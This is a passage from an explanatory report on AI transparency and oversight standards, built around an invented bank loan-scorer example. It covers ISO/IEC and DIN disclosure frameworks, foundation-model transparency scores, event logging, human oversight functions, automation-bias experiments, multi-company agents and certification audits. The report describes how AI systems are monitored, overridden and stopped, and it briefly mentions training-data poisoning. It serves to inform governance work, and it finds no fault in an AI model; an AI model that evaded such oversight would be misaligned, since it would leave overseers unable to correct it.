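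One model-level element covers dependence on other models, which would matter if the scorer used another company's language model to read payslips. Another covers models in evolutive systems, which a 2024 ISO/IEC draft defined as systems whose behaviour can change without an explicit action by the developer. If the scorer kept learning from new repayments, the same application could score 54 in March and 61 in June, so the loan officer would need a warning.

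The draft also explained that datasets have their own level because several systems can reuse the same dataset for different purposes. If the software company also trained a fraud detector on the loan records, it could attach the same dataset description to both products.

### Choosing elements for each reader

Nobody needs every element, and ISO/IEC 12792 describes how each one relates to different stakeholders' objectives, so the bank can start with who needs the information and why. According to ISO/IEC, a customer may want to determine whether a system suits its situation, while an auditor assesses whether the system meets requirements. The bank would therefore look at intended purposes, limitations and comparisons before buying the scorer. Its auditor would care more about the testing process, the logs and configuration management, which shows which version was running. A trade union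 would probably look first at labour practices.

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) similarly treats transparency as a relation between a system and a set of questions. The loan scorer could then be transparent to an auditor who asks which version produced a score, but opaque to an applicant who asks why she got 54. The paper also points out that some systems can't supply the information needed to answer certain questions. If the scorer keeps no logs, the software company can only report that under the taxonomy's logging element. The taxonomy would show that the information is missing, but someone would still have to build logging into the scorer to produce it.

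### Reasons to withhold information

Unlike the 2024 draft, the published standard has a clause on disclosure constraints. Four conflicts commonly limit what an organisation can usefully disclose.

Companies most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many purposes. Anthropic stated that the information was proprietary for 27 of the index's 100 items. Google argued more specifically that figures on computing power, combined with the model's architecture and a summary of its training data, could show competitors the company's approach, even if each fact revealed little by itself.

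That concern is reasonable for details of how a model is built, but it is a much weaker reason to hide how often the finished model is wrong, since a rival can't copy the loan scorer from its error rate for self-employed people. The software company can also show sensitive details to a regulator without publishing them, as the EU Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Privacy limits disclosure even when a document names nobody. Suppose the bank publishes repayment rates for small groups, and one group contains three people. A reader who knows that two of them repaid can work out whether the third did. The bank could avoid this by merging small groups, but it would then disclose less about how the scorer treats each one.

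Security is a good reason to leave out details but seldom to avoid a whole subject. Google told Wan and colleagues that disclosures about training data could help attackers poison it. But eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described the measures that protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues believe companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

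Too much information can also be a problem. A loan officer given a forty-page document will probably not find the sentence about self-employed applicants while one is sitting in front of her. In the house-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes. This is a reason to give the officer a single page with a link to the rest, but not to keep the other thirty-nine pages from an auditor.

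Some techniques reduce these conflicts. The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 12792 defined a digital fingerprint, a code that is computed from a document and changes whenever the document does. The software company could publish the fingerprint of its training data while keeping the data private. An auditor who later received the data could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had swapped the file.

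ISO/IEC 12792 names and explains the elements but doesn't specify how much an organisation must disclose. The software company could describe three flattering elements in the standard's vocabulary and leave out the rest. One of the standard's stated aims is to serve as a basis for more specific standards for particular technologies, industries or regions.

### Eight questions in DIN SPEC 91528

In August 2026, the German standards institute DIN published *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (DIN SPEC 91528), which offers a method for working out what transparency a particular system needs. It is free to download, whereas the ISO/IEC taxonomy costs 181 Swiss francs.

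The project began because existing documents, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989 and the OECD's classification of AI systems, differed over which properties to disclose and how to describe them. Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues (2026), who wrote the specification, do not regard transparency as an end in itself. They want it to help people make informed decisions about using a system and its results. Their method therefore consists of eight guiding questions, each with a list of categories for possible answers. Applied to what the loan officer should know, the questions might produce these answers:

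| Question | Answer for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| What? | The meaning of the score, its error rates, its main reasons and the power to overrule it |
| Why? | To help her notice a wrong score before she refuses someone |
| Which impact? | Fewer applicants lose loans that they could have repaid |
| From whom? | The software company for error rates and limits; the bank for the cut-off and the override procedure |
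| To whom? | Officers who know lending but not statistics |
| How? | One page, linked from the screen that shows the score |
| When? | During training, at each decision and after every change of model |
| Which context? | Personal loans in a branch, with about ten minutes for each application |

"From whom?" is probably the most valuable question for the bank, because it exposes information that each company expects the other to supply. "When?" is easy to neglect, but an error rate that was correct at launch could be badly out of date two years later.

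The specification's main worked example is the AI Act's transparency requirements for high-risk systems. DIN puts the items listed in Article 13 under the question "What?", which suits an article that consists mostly of required content. The other questions show how much the article leaves to the people applying it. When a bank receives the instructions as the deployer, for example, someone there still has to decide what each officer sees and when.

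*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that deployers could use the information they receive under Article 13 to build their own explanations for the people affected. The bank would then use the software company's instructions to write its own documents, rather than simply forwarding the instructions.

Other examples in DIN SPEC 91528 cover a dermatology app, a system that recommends supply decisions, and robots that work with people to assemble and dismantle products. The robot example has two cards, one with standard questions for any AI system and one adapted to the application. The bank could likewise use a general card for all its AI tools and a specific one for the loan scorer.

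The specification carries less weight than an international standard. According to the business plan from DIN (2024), a consortium decides by simple majority and needs only three members, who must come from different organisations but don't have to represent different interests. The plan also ruled out a draft for public comment. The founding members included research institutes, testing companies and Deutsche Bank, but no consumer group. These are good reasons not to treat the document as a European consensus, though they matter less because it contains a set of questions and doesn't set a pass mark.

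### A page for the loan officer

The bank could use the answers in the table to write a notice like this one. The figures are invented, and the notice assumes that the software company has added a function that gives reasons.

> This score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a personal loan. It runs from 0 to 100, and the bank lends at 60 or above. About one in eight people with a score of 54 would fail to repay. The score uses income, existing debts, years in the current job and missed payments. It is wrong for about 8% of applicants overall and 19% of self-employed applicants. If a self-employed applicant scores below 60, ask a senior officer to review the application before you refuse it. Before any refusal, open "Reasons" and check the debts and missed payments with the applicant, because they may belong to someone else with the same name. You may overrule the score in either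 direction by selecting "Override" and writing down why. The bank does not count overrides against you. Do not use the score for mortgages, tenants or job applicants. Report problems to the model manager, whose number is on your screen. This page describes version 3.2 and was last checked on 2 November 2026.

The notice leaves out most of the taxonomy, including the hardware, the training procedure and the carbon footprint. The officer can't use any of this in a ten-minute interview, but the bank should keep it for the validator and the auditor. The sentence about overrides matters as much as the error rates, because an officer who fears blame for overruling the score may follow it even when she has noticed a mistake.

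The bank should test the page before relying on it, for example by giving ten officers the file of a self-employed applicant who scored 58 and counting how many send it for review. If only four do, the bank has disclosed the right fact in a form that most officers don't act on.

### The EU form for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate disclosure duties for developers of general-purpose models, which researchers usually call foundation models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice that developers can sign and use to show that they comply.

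The code includes a model documentation form, a template with legal backing. It has fields for the model's architecture and size, its licence, its intended uses, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy it used. The form also marks whether each item should go to the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build the model into their own systems. The companies receive their items without having to ask, but the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs.

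Suppose the software company uses a general-purpose model to read applicants' payslips. The model's developer must give the software company enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The bank has to get this information from the software company. The applicant receives none of it, although she can read the public summary of training content that the Act requires developers to publish. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence normally doesn't have to supply the documentation, but it still has to publish the summary.

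Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the mandatory duties. When Wan and colleagues wrote their paper, seven of the 13 companies they studied had signed in full and xAI had signed in part. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the documented information, so a company could complete every field of the form and still tell the public little more than before.

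### What large developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies that build foundation models make public. Its latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices. The research team compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents. Two researchers then scored each company independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

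| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The editions are only loosely comparable, so the rise and sharp fall in the table may partly reflect changes in method. In 2024 the team began asking companies to write their own reports, which revealed information that had not been public. In 2025 it replaced or reworked all but nine of the indicators and made several of them stricter. For instance, a company no longer earns a point for stating that its language model is capable of "text generation".

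Specific items that companies stopped disclosing are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information for its newer model in 2025. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower than before, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31. The other two improved, IBM from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

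Companies disclosed least about the resources used to build their models, averaging 9.2 out of 34 points. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so readers can't tell how much of a high test score comes from training on the test questions.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. IBM even published the approximate cost of building one of its models, $10 million. Its example suggests that other companies could disclose much of what they withhold, though it doesn't refute Google's argument, since a company with a more advanced model may have more secrets to lose.

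The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for such information than consumers do, because businesses take on some of the model's risks. A bank may therefore be able to get answers that an individual applicant can't.

### How completely developers fill in model cards

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can share AI models, usually with a model card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) searched 32,111 of its cards for keywords that indicated each standard section. The training section was filled in on 74.3% of cards, but the limitations section on only 17.4%, evaluation on 15.4% and environmental impact on 2.0%. Software appeared to have written about 85% of the environmental sections.

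A larger study from July 2026 suggests that little has changed. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 models on the same site. An AI bill of materials is a structured inventory of what went into a model. The study found these entries:

| Field | Models with an entry | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39% |
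| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 10% |
| Energy consumption | 19 | 0.02% |

The two studies found almost the same share for limitations, although they used different methods. Some of the 2026 results need caution. No model had an entry for intended use, yet other studies have found model cards that describe it. The entries are most likely missing because the information didn't reach that field of the inventory, not because every developer left it out.

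Results also depend on which models researchers choose. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined only 100 cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, far above the 15.4% in the 2024 study. The cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but rarely in depth. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that the most popular models on Hugging Face were documented no more thoroughly than less popular ones.

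Sharing a model is also different from documenting it. In August 2026 Mozilla analysed 16 notable models that their developers described as open. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI calls for. A bank could download such a model and inspect every parameter without learning whose data it was trained on.

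### What scores and fill rates cannot measure

Counting disclosures does not establish whether they are true. The index's researchers used reports and public documents to judge whether companies had disclosed enough to earn a point. They didn't audit the companies' data centres or training data, so a false but detailed answer could score better than an honest refusal to disclose.

A company can earn a point without making the information public. Wan and colleagues also give one if the company states that it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it, and generally if a contract forbids disclosure and the company explains this. The rule is fair to companies that rent their computers, but readers still won't find out how much energy a model used.

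The total also treats every indicator as equally important. A company earns one point for publishing an organisation chart and one for reporting the overlap between its training data and its tests, although the overlap is far more useful to a customer deciding whether to trust the results. Companies that put in the effort to write their own reports scored about twice as much as the others, partly because they revealed things that outsiders could not have found. The bank should therefore read the answers that matter to its own system and pay little attention to the total.

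Fill rates for model cards have a similar weakness, because a sentence can fill a section without helping anyone. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* gives the example of a card that describes a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a type of language model). Readers learn that the model handles Dutch, but not whether it suits news, reviews or transcripts of speech. The software company could likewise write "results may vary" in the limitations section of its card, and a keyword search would count the section as complete.

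## Event logs and human oversight in the draft European standards of 2026

Datasheets, model cards and notices describe how the loan scorer should work. To find out why the bank refused a particular applicant, an investigator needs records from the day of the refusal. Someone at the bank also needs the power to stop or undo a wrong refusal. Two draft European standards cover these needs, prEN 18229-1 for logging and prEN 18229-3 for human oversight. Neither gives a presumption of conformity yet. The logging draft went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and the German enquiry on the oversight draft ran until 7 October. For now, companies can use non-binding advice such as the human oversight guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025).

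### Choosing which events to record

The logging draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't occur. If a bank's debt records are supposed to update every night and one night they don't, the missed update is an event, and it is probably more useful to record than the hundreds of successful updates.

The draft selects events for logging according to four purposes, because recording every change would produce more data than anyone could read. The examples in the table are invented.

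| Purpose in prEN 18229-1 | Events the software company might log |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations | A debt record that matches the applicant's name but not her date of birth |
| Spotting substantial modifications | A new model version, or a request to score a mortgage |
| Monitoring after sale | A rise in the error rate for self-employed applicants |
| Helping the deployer monitor operation | A failed update of the debt records, or an officer's override |

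Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data are subject to extra logging requirements. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

prEN 18229-1 refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for the details of logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. The proposal for the international standard, on file at BSI, already cited the EU's draft AI Act of November 2022. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft stage by June 2026.

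Under the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN put out for enquiry, a provider considers risk in three decisions: which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events to log. For the loan scorer, the software company could start with a harm, such as a wrongful refusal, and look for possible causes. One cause could be counting another customer's debts as the applicant's, so the log should record where each debt figure came from. Without this analysis, an engineer might log only the total debt.

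The provider must explain and justify its criteria for choosing what to log in the technical documentation. A regulator can then challenge those criteria if the company left out the source of the debts. According to the introduction to the international draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. The European draft therefore has a clause on continually reassessing the list.

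prEN 18229-1 also requires the provider to decide how much traceability the system needs. For the purposes of the AI Act, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify two things. The system must have matched the version placed on the market, and it must have stayed within its intended purpose. This is much narrower than Kroll's idea of traceability, which extends to the people and choices behind a system. Under the draft's definition, the refusal could be fully traceable even if the debts belonged to someone else, because the approved version of the scorer was doing its intended job of scoring a personal loan. The applicant therefore depends on the first purpose in the table, the analysis of hazardous situations. The draft's definition of harm helps her there, since it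 includes interference with fundamental rights even when the person affected doesn't know about it.

### Keeping logs without exposing people

The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months could easily be too short for a loan applicant who asks for her credit file two years after being refused and finds another customer's debts in it. The logging draft partly deals with this. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Whether a refused loan counts as irreversible harm is debatable, but an applicant who lost a house because of it would have a good case.

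Keeping logs for a long time conflicts with privacy. A bank's log of a loan decision, for example, contains the applicant's income and debts. According to VDE, the international draft reserves long-term storage for logs that regulations or other legal purposes require. It also calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs. An outside party may have access only with permission, and only if it can store the logs securely and delete them when it no longer needs them. An audit firm can promise that, but a loan applicant who stores the logs on a laptop may struggle to, so the bank would probably have to give her an extract.

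The bank could reduce the risk by replacing her name with a number and keeping the key elsewhere. But the log has to contain the figures the scorer received, including any errors, and not just a link to her file. If someone later corrected the file, the link would lead to the corrected debts, which would not explain the score of 54.

Logs also need protection from people who might be embarrassed by what they contain. The international draft lists integrity checks, which confirm that nobody has tampered with the data, as a possible part of a logging process. At the bank, neither the loan officer nor her manager should be able to edit the entries.

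### A log of one refusal

In the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can include a timestamp, its source, an event-type code, the recorded data and a severity rating. An informative annex gives an example of an information model, which specifies how these parts relate to each other. Because the annex isn't binding, two suppliers could both follow the standard and still produce logs that can't be combined without conversion.

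The following invented log covers one refusal on 12 November 2026. The application number, 4417, links all the entries. The log omits the severity rating because every entry was routine.

| Time | Source | Event | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Application system | Input | Income €31,000; debts €18,000, from credit record 88203; three years in job; one missed payment |
| 10:02:12 | Scorer, version 3.2 | Output | Score 54; cut-off 60 |
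| 10:02:12 | Reasons function, version 3.2 | Explanation | Debts lowered the score most; with debts of €9,000 it would be 61 |
| 10:02:14 | Officer's screen | Display | Score shown to officer 27 |
| 10:02:40 | Officer's screen | User action | Officer 27 opened "Reasons" |
| 10:02:51 | Officer's screen | Decision | Refused; no override; comment field empty |
| 10:20:05 | Letter system | Notice | Letter sent with the explanation above |

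This is more than the guidance on event logs in ISO/IEC 42001 suggests, since it includes the model version and the reasons. An investigator could use it to answer some questions but not others:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which model scored the applicant? | Version 3.2 |
| Did the bank follow its own rule? | Yes, since 54 is below 60 |
| Can anyone reproduce the score? | Yes, if the software company has kept version 3.2 |
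| Where did the debts come from? | Credit record 88203 |
| Did the officer open the reasons before refusing? | Yes, 11 seconds before |
| Were the debts really the applicant's? | Unknown; the investigator has to compare the credit record with her identity documents |
| Was the explanation faithful? | Unknown; someone has to change the debts and run the model again |
| Was the officer free to overrule the score? | Unknown; her manager may discourage it |
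| Did the officer think about the case? | Unknown |

The last question matters most for human oversight. Eleven seconds is long enough to read two lines about debts, but not to ask the applicant whether they are hers. Still, the officer may have discussed them with her before opening the page. Requiring officers to spend at least a minute on the reasons wouldn't help much, because an officer could leave the page open while answering email.

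Many logs together are more informative than one. If officer 27 has refused 400 people in a row without overriding the scorer, her manager should ask why. But the scorer may have been right all 400 times. To find out whether she would notice a wrong score, the bank has to show her some that it knows are wrong.

### Three kinds of oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act lets a provider build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must then appoint people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains. The oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, divides the measures into three categories, which the bank might use as follows:

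- **Retrospective review:** each week a senior officer re-examines 50 refusals from the week before.
- **Alert-triggered intervention:** the scorer holds back any refusal that rests on a debt record with a different date of birth until an officer has checked it.
- **Continuous monitoring:** an employee watches approval rates during the day and suspends the scorer if they suddenly fall.

Each kind misses errors that another could catch. The weekly review can find errors that nobody anticipated, but by then an applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy. The alert comes in time, but only for errors that someone anticipated. Continuous monitoring would detect a failed update that affected hundreds of applicants, though probably not a single case of mistaken identity.

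The choice depends largely on the reaction timeframe, which has its own clause in the draft. In practice, this is how long a person has to notice a problem and act before it causes harm. For a refused loan, it might be the 17 minutes before the letter is sent, or the few days before the house seller finds another buyer. A person who needs ten minutes to check a file could intervene in either case, but could not stop a machine that can injure someone in a fifth of a second.

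The draft covers such cases separately, as situations in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A provider could then build in limits that act without a person, such as a maximum speed, and have people review the results afterwards. An authority should check that the obstacle is technical. If the bank offered instant loans online at night, no officer could review a refusal within two seconds, but that time limit would be a business decision, because the bank could make the refusal provisional until morning.

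Oversight can also fail when reviewers have too much to check. Suppose the scorer raises 300 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take 50 hours, but five officers on eight-hour shifts have only 40. They would have to rush or skip some, and the log would still record a human review for every alert they closed. The draft includes a clause on overload and conflict, and another on reviewing who has been assigned to oversight.

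SC 42 is preparing international guidance on the subject too. Its draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, was open for comment until February 2026.

### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

An officer who notices an error needs some way to act on it. The oversight draft has requirements for four functions, which correspond to powers listed in Article 14. For the loan scorer they could look like this:

- **Disregard:** the officer sets the score aside and assesses the application herself.
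- **Override:** she replaces the refusal with an approval and writes down why.
- **Reverse:** she undoes a decision that has already taken effect, for example by withdrawing a refusal letter and correcting the record.
- **Safe state transition:** she or a manager puts the scorer into a condition in which it can't do further harm.

The safe state is the hardest of these to design for a bank. A factory robot can often stop moving, but a bank that stops lending altogether also hurts applicants it would have approved. A better safe state would have officers assess applications by hand, which works only if the bank still employs people who know how. Reversal also has limits, because withdrawing a refusal doesn't recover a house the applicant has already lost.

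The draft also covers support for interpreting outputs, which the software company's reasons function could provide, and training material for the people assigned to oversight.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Several experiments have measured how well reviewers resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and the results are mostly discouraging.

The study closest to the bank's situation is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, they said they put their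 company's interests before fairness. The interviews also pointed to a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI*, also from 2025. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

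Neither result is surprising if the reviewers saw one case at a time, because discrimination is hard to recognise in a single decision. Reviewers can also miss errors of fact, which should be easier to catch. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received correct advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group given correct advice and 73.3% in the other group. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, but this was not enough to protect them from its mistakes.

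Experience seems to help people resist wrong suggestions, but only partly. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

These experiments used planted errors or artificial tasks, and errors were much more common than in a well-tested product. Reviewers at work might do better because their decisions have real consequences, or worse because they see so few errors that they stop looking. The studies therefore don't show what share of wrong scores the bank's officers would catch, but they are strong evidence against assuming that a reviewer who can notice a wrong score will do so.

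The clause on testing for automation bias may therefore be the most valuable part of prEN 18229-3. The draft also has a clause on making people aware of the bias, but the doctors' results suggest that awareness alone achieves little. The bank could test its officers by giving each of them 50 past applications, ten of which contain an error such as another person's debts, and showing the scores to only one group. If officers without scores catch seven of the ten errors and officers with scores catch four, seeing the scores has led officers to miss three more errors. The bank should also count how often officers overrule a correct score, because an officer who overruled every score would catch every error but make the scores useless.

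A cheaper assessment would use a checklist to confirm that the bank has appointed an officer, trained her and given her an override button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares the two approaches and warns that checklists may fall short of the AI Act's aim of reducing risks. An exhaustive checklist is hard to write because one could always add another requirement, such as a maximum shift length. It is also unclear how often to repeat the assessment. In a test with planted errors, officers who know they are being tested may look more carefully, so the bank should mix some test files into ordinary work.

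### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green drew a more radical conclusion from earlier evidence of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they had two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

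The example log shows how this could happen at the bank. It records that officer 27 saw the score, opened the reasons and chose not to override, but not that the software company matched debts by name alone or that her manager expects a decision every ten minutes. A careless investigator would conclude that the officer was at fault, although she had less control over the outcome than the company or her manager. Logging officers' actions in more detail could make this worse unless the bank also records the decisions of the people who designed the process.

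Green proposed moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

prEN 18229-3 answers part of this. Testing for automation bias could produce the evidence that Green wants, and the clauses on reaction time and overload concern whether a person can realistically do the job. The draft also limits the residual risk in cases where the deployer carries out the oversight, which should make it harder for the software company to leave a serious fault in the scorer and rely on the bank's officers to catch it. These are real improvements over a rule that merely requires a human in the loop.

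The remaining questions are outside the draft's scope, because it is a standard for systems that someone has already decided to build. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) warns against "tunnel vision" about human intervention, since the decision itself may be unethical however well a person reviews it. Its example is a civil servant who might once have judged a family's finances by talking to them at home. An algorithm changes that whole process, and adding a reviewer at the end does not restore the conversation with the family.

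Green's first stage would suit the bank well, although he wrote about governments and a private bank doesn't need democratic approval for its products. Before it buys the scorer, the bank could require evidence that officers make better decisions with it than without it, and drop the plan if they don't. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also treats human oversight as one important control among the governance measures an automated system needs. If officers catch only four errors in ten in the tests, the bank should fix the matching of debt records instead of giving the officers more training.

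### Agents that work across several companies

Unlike the loan scorer, which does one thing, an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing them as it goes and often using other companies' systems. Suppose the applicant asks her agent to find a loan. It contacts the bank's agent, which requests details of her debts from a credit agency's agent and starts a subagent to read her payslips. If the bank wrongly refuses the loan, the explanation may be spread across four or five logs at three companies.

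The logging drafts fit this case only partly. ISO/IEC 24970 allows for logs from interacting AI systems and mentions handing decisions from one to another. It requires traceability between events where necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's intended purpose and technically feasible. The bank could argue that linking its log to the credit agency's isn't feasible because the companies use different application numbers and formats. The definition of traceability in prEN 18229-1 also assumes a system with a known version and intended purpose, and that purpose is harder to state for an agent that can book a flight one day and apply for a loan the next.

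Even a complete set of linked logs would not show who had authorised what. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of an agent that books a trip and exceeds its owner's budget. Working out who is liable requires knowing which entities took part, what authority each had and what each did. Identifying the software isn't enough, because two copies of the same agent can act for different people with different permissions. A service may need to check only that an agent has permission to act, not whose agent it is.

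This last distinction matters for privacy. An airline ordinarily records that someone looked at a flight. A full record of an agent's instructions might also reveal that the person needed a flight suited to a medical condition and was travelling to a job interview that they were hiding from their employer. Flanagan worries that the identifiers companies exchange to establish trust in agents could let those companies link one person's activities across many services. A good design would therefore let an investigator combine logs from different services after a complaint, without letting every company do so all the time.

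Human oversight becomes harder too. If an agent takes 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Nobody can carefully approve every step, and a person who tries will soon click "yes" out of habit. The categories in prEN 18229-3 are still useful. The applicant's agent could compare loans freely, with a review afterwards, but stop for her approval before it signs a contract or sends her payslips to another company, since those steps are the hardest to reverse. The four functions work less well, because the bank can put its own agent into a safe state but cannot stop the credit agency's agent, and reversing one step may not undo what other agents have already done with the result.

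Work on standards for AI agents is at an early stage. In early 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on interoperable and secure agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), NIST asked for comments on agent security by March and on a concept paper about agent identity by April. In October NIST staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission.

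The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has groups working on delegated permissions and on the identity of running software. At its autumn meeting in San Francisco, it also held a session called AUDIT on delegation and traceability for agents. This was a "Birds of a Feather" session, where the IETF discusses whether a subject needs a working group, so it is a long way from a finished standard.

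Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists ISO, IEEE, the OpenID Foundation and several other bodies working on parts of the subject, and finds less duplication between the IETF and the web standards body W3C than one might expect. Identity protocols can establish which agent asked for the applicant's debts and whether it had permission, while the European drafts cover what the bank's own system did with that information. Because the work is divided in this way, a company like the bank has to connect the two by contract for now, for example by requiring the credit agency to return a shared case number with every record and to keep its logs for as long as the bank keeps its own.

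## What certificates and audits show, 2025 to 2026

The bank keeps its own logs and tests its own officers, so outsiders have to trust the results unless someone independent checks them. A company can pay a certification body to audit its management system against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate if the system meets the requirements.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The certificate attests that a management system with a stated scope met the standard's requirements when the certifier audited it, not that any particular model is accurate, safe or explainable. If the bank's certificate covers "the use of AI in personal lending", it doesn't cover the scoring tool in the collections department. Within that scope, the auditor checks whether the bank assessed its risks properly and did what it had decided to do. Two lenders could therefore hold the same certificate even if only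 one of them explains its refusals.

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. It sets out a three-year cycle:

1. **Stage 1:** the auditor reads documents such as the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and decides whether the bank is ready for a full audit.
2. **Stage 2:** the auditor interviews staff and examines records to find out whether they work as the documents describe. The bank must correct any major failure before it gets a certificate, but for a minor one an acceptable plan is enough.
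3. **Surveillance:** the certifier returns at least once a year to check parts of the system.
4. **Recertification:** the certifier audits the whole system again before the three years are up.

Auditors examine samples, which makes them much better at finding common failures than rare ones. Suppose the bank refuses 4,000 applicants a year and 40 of those refusals, or 1%, rest on another person's debts. If the auditor picks 25 refusals at random, the chance that none of the 40 is among them is

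$$0.99^{25} \approx 78\%$$

If a tenth of the bank's letters lacked reasons, an auditor checking the same sample would miss the fault only about 7% of the time. Even if the sample included one of the 40, the file would look normal unless the auditor compared the credit record with the applicant's identity documents.

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, assess whether certifiers are competent and impartial. Unaccredited firms can also sell certificates, so buyers should check that a certificate names an accreditation body as well as the certifier.

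### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management certification as a new market that needs its own competence criteria. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets these criteria and adds other rules to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The details below come from the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), which could differ in places from the published text.

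The draft's strictest rules concern conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise a certification client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. For example, an auditor could tell the bank that nobody tests its explanations, but could not recommend a particular test to buy.

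The audit team must understand the client's type of AI and what the client uses it for. One person seldom knows both, so a certifier can pair, for example, a statistician with someone who knows consumer lending.

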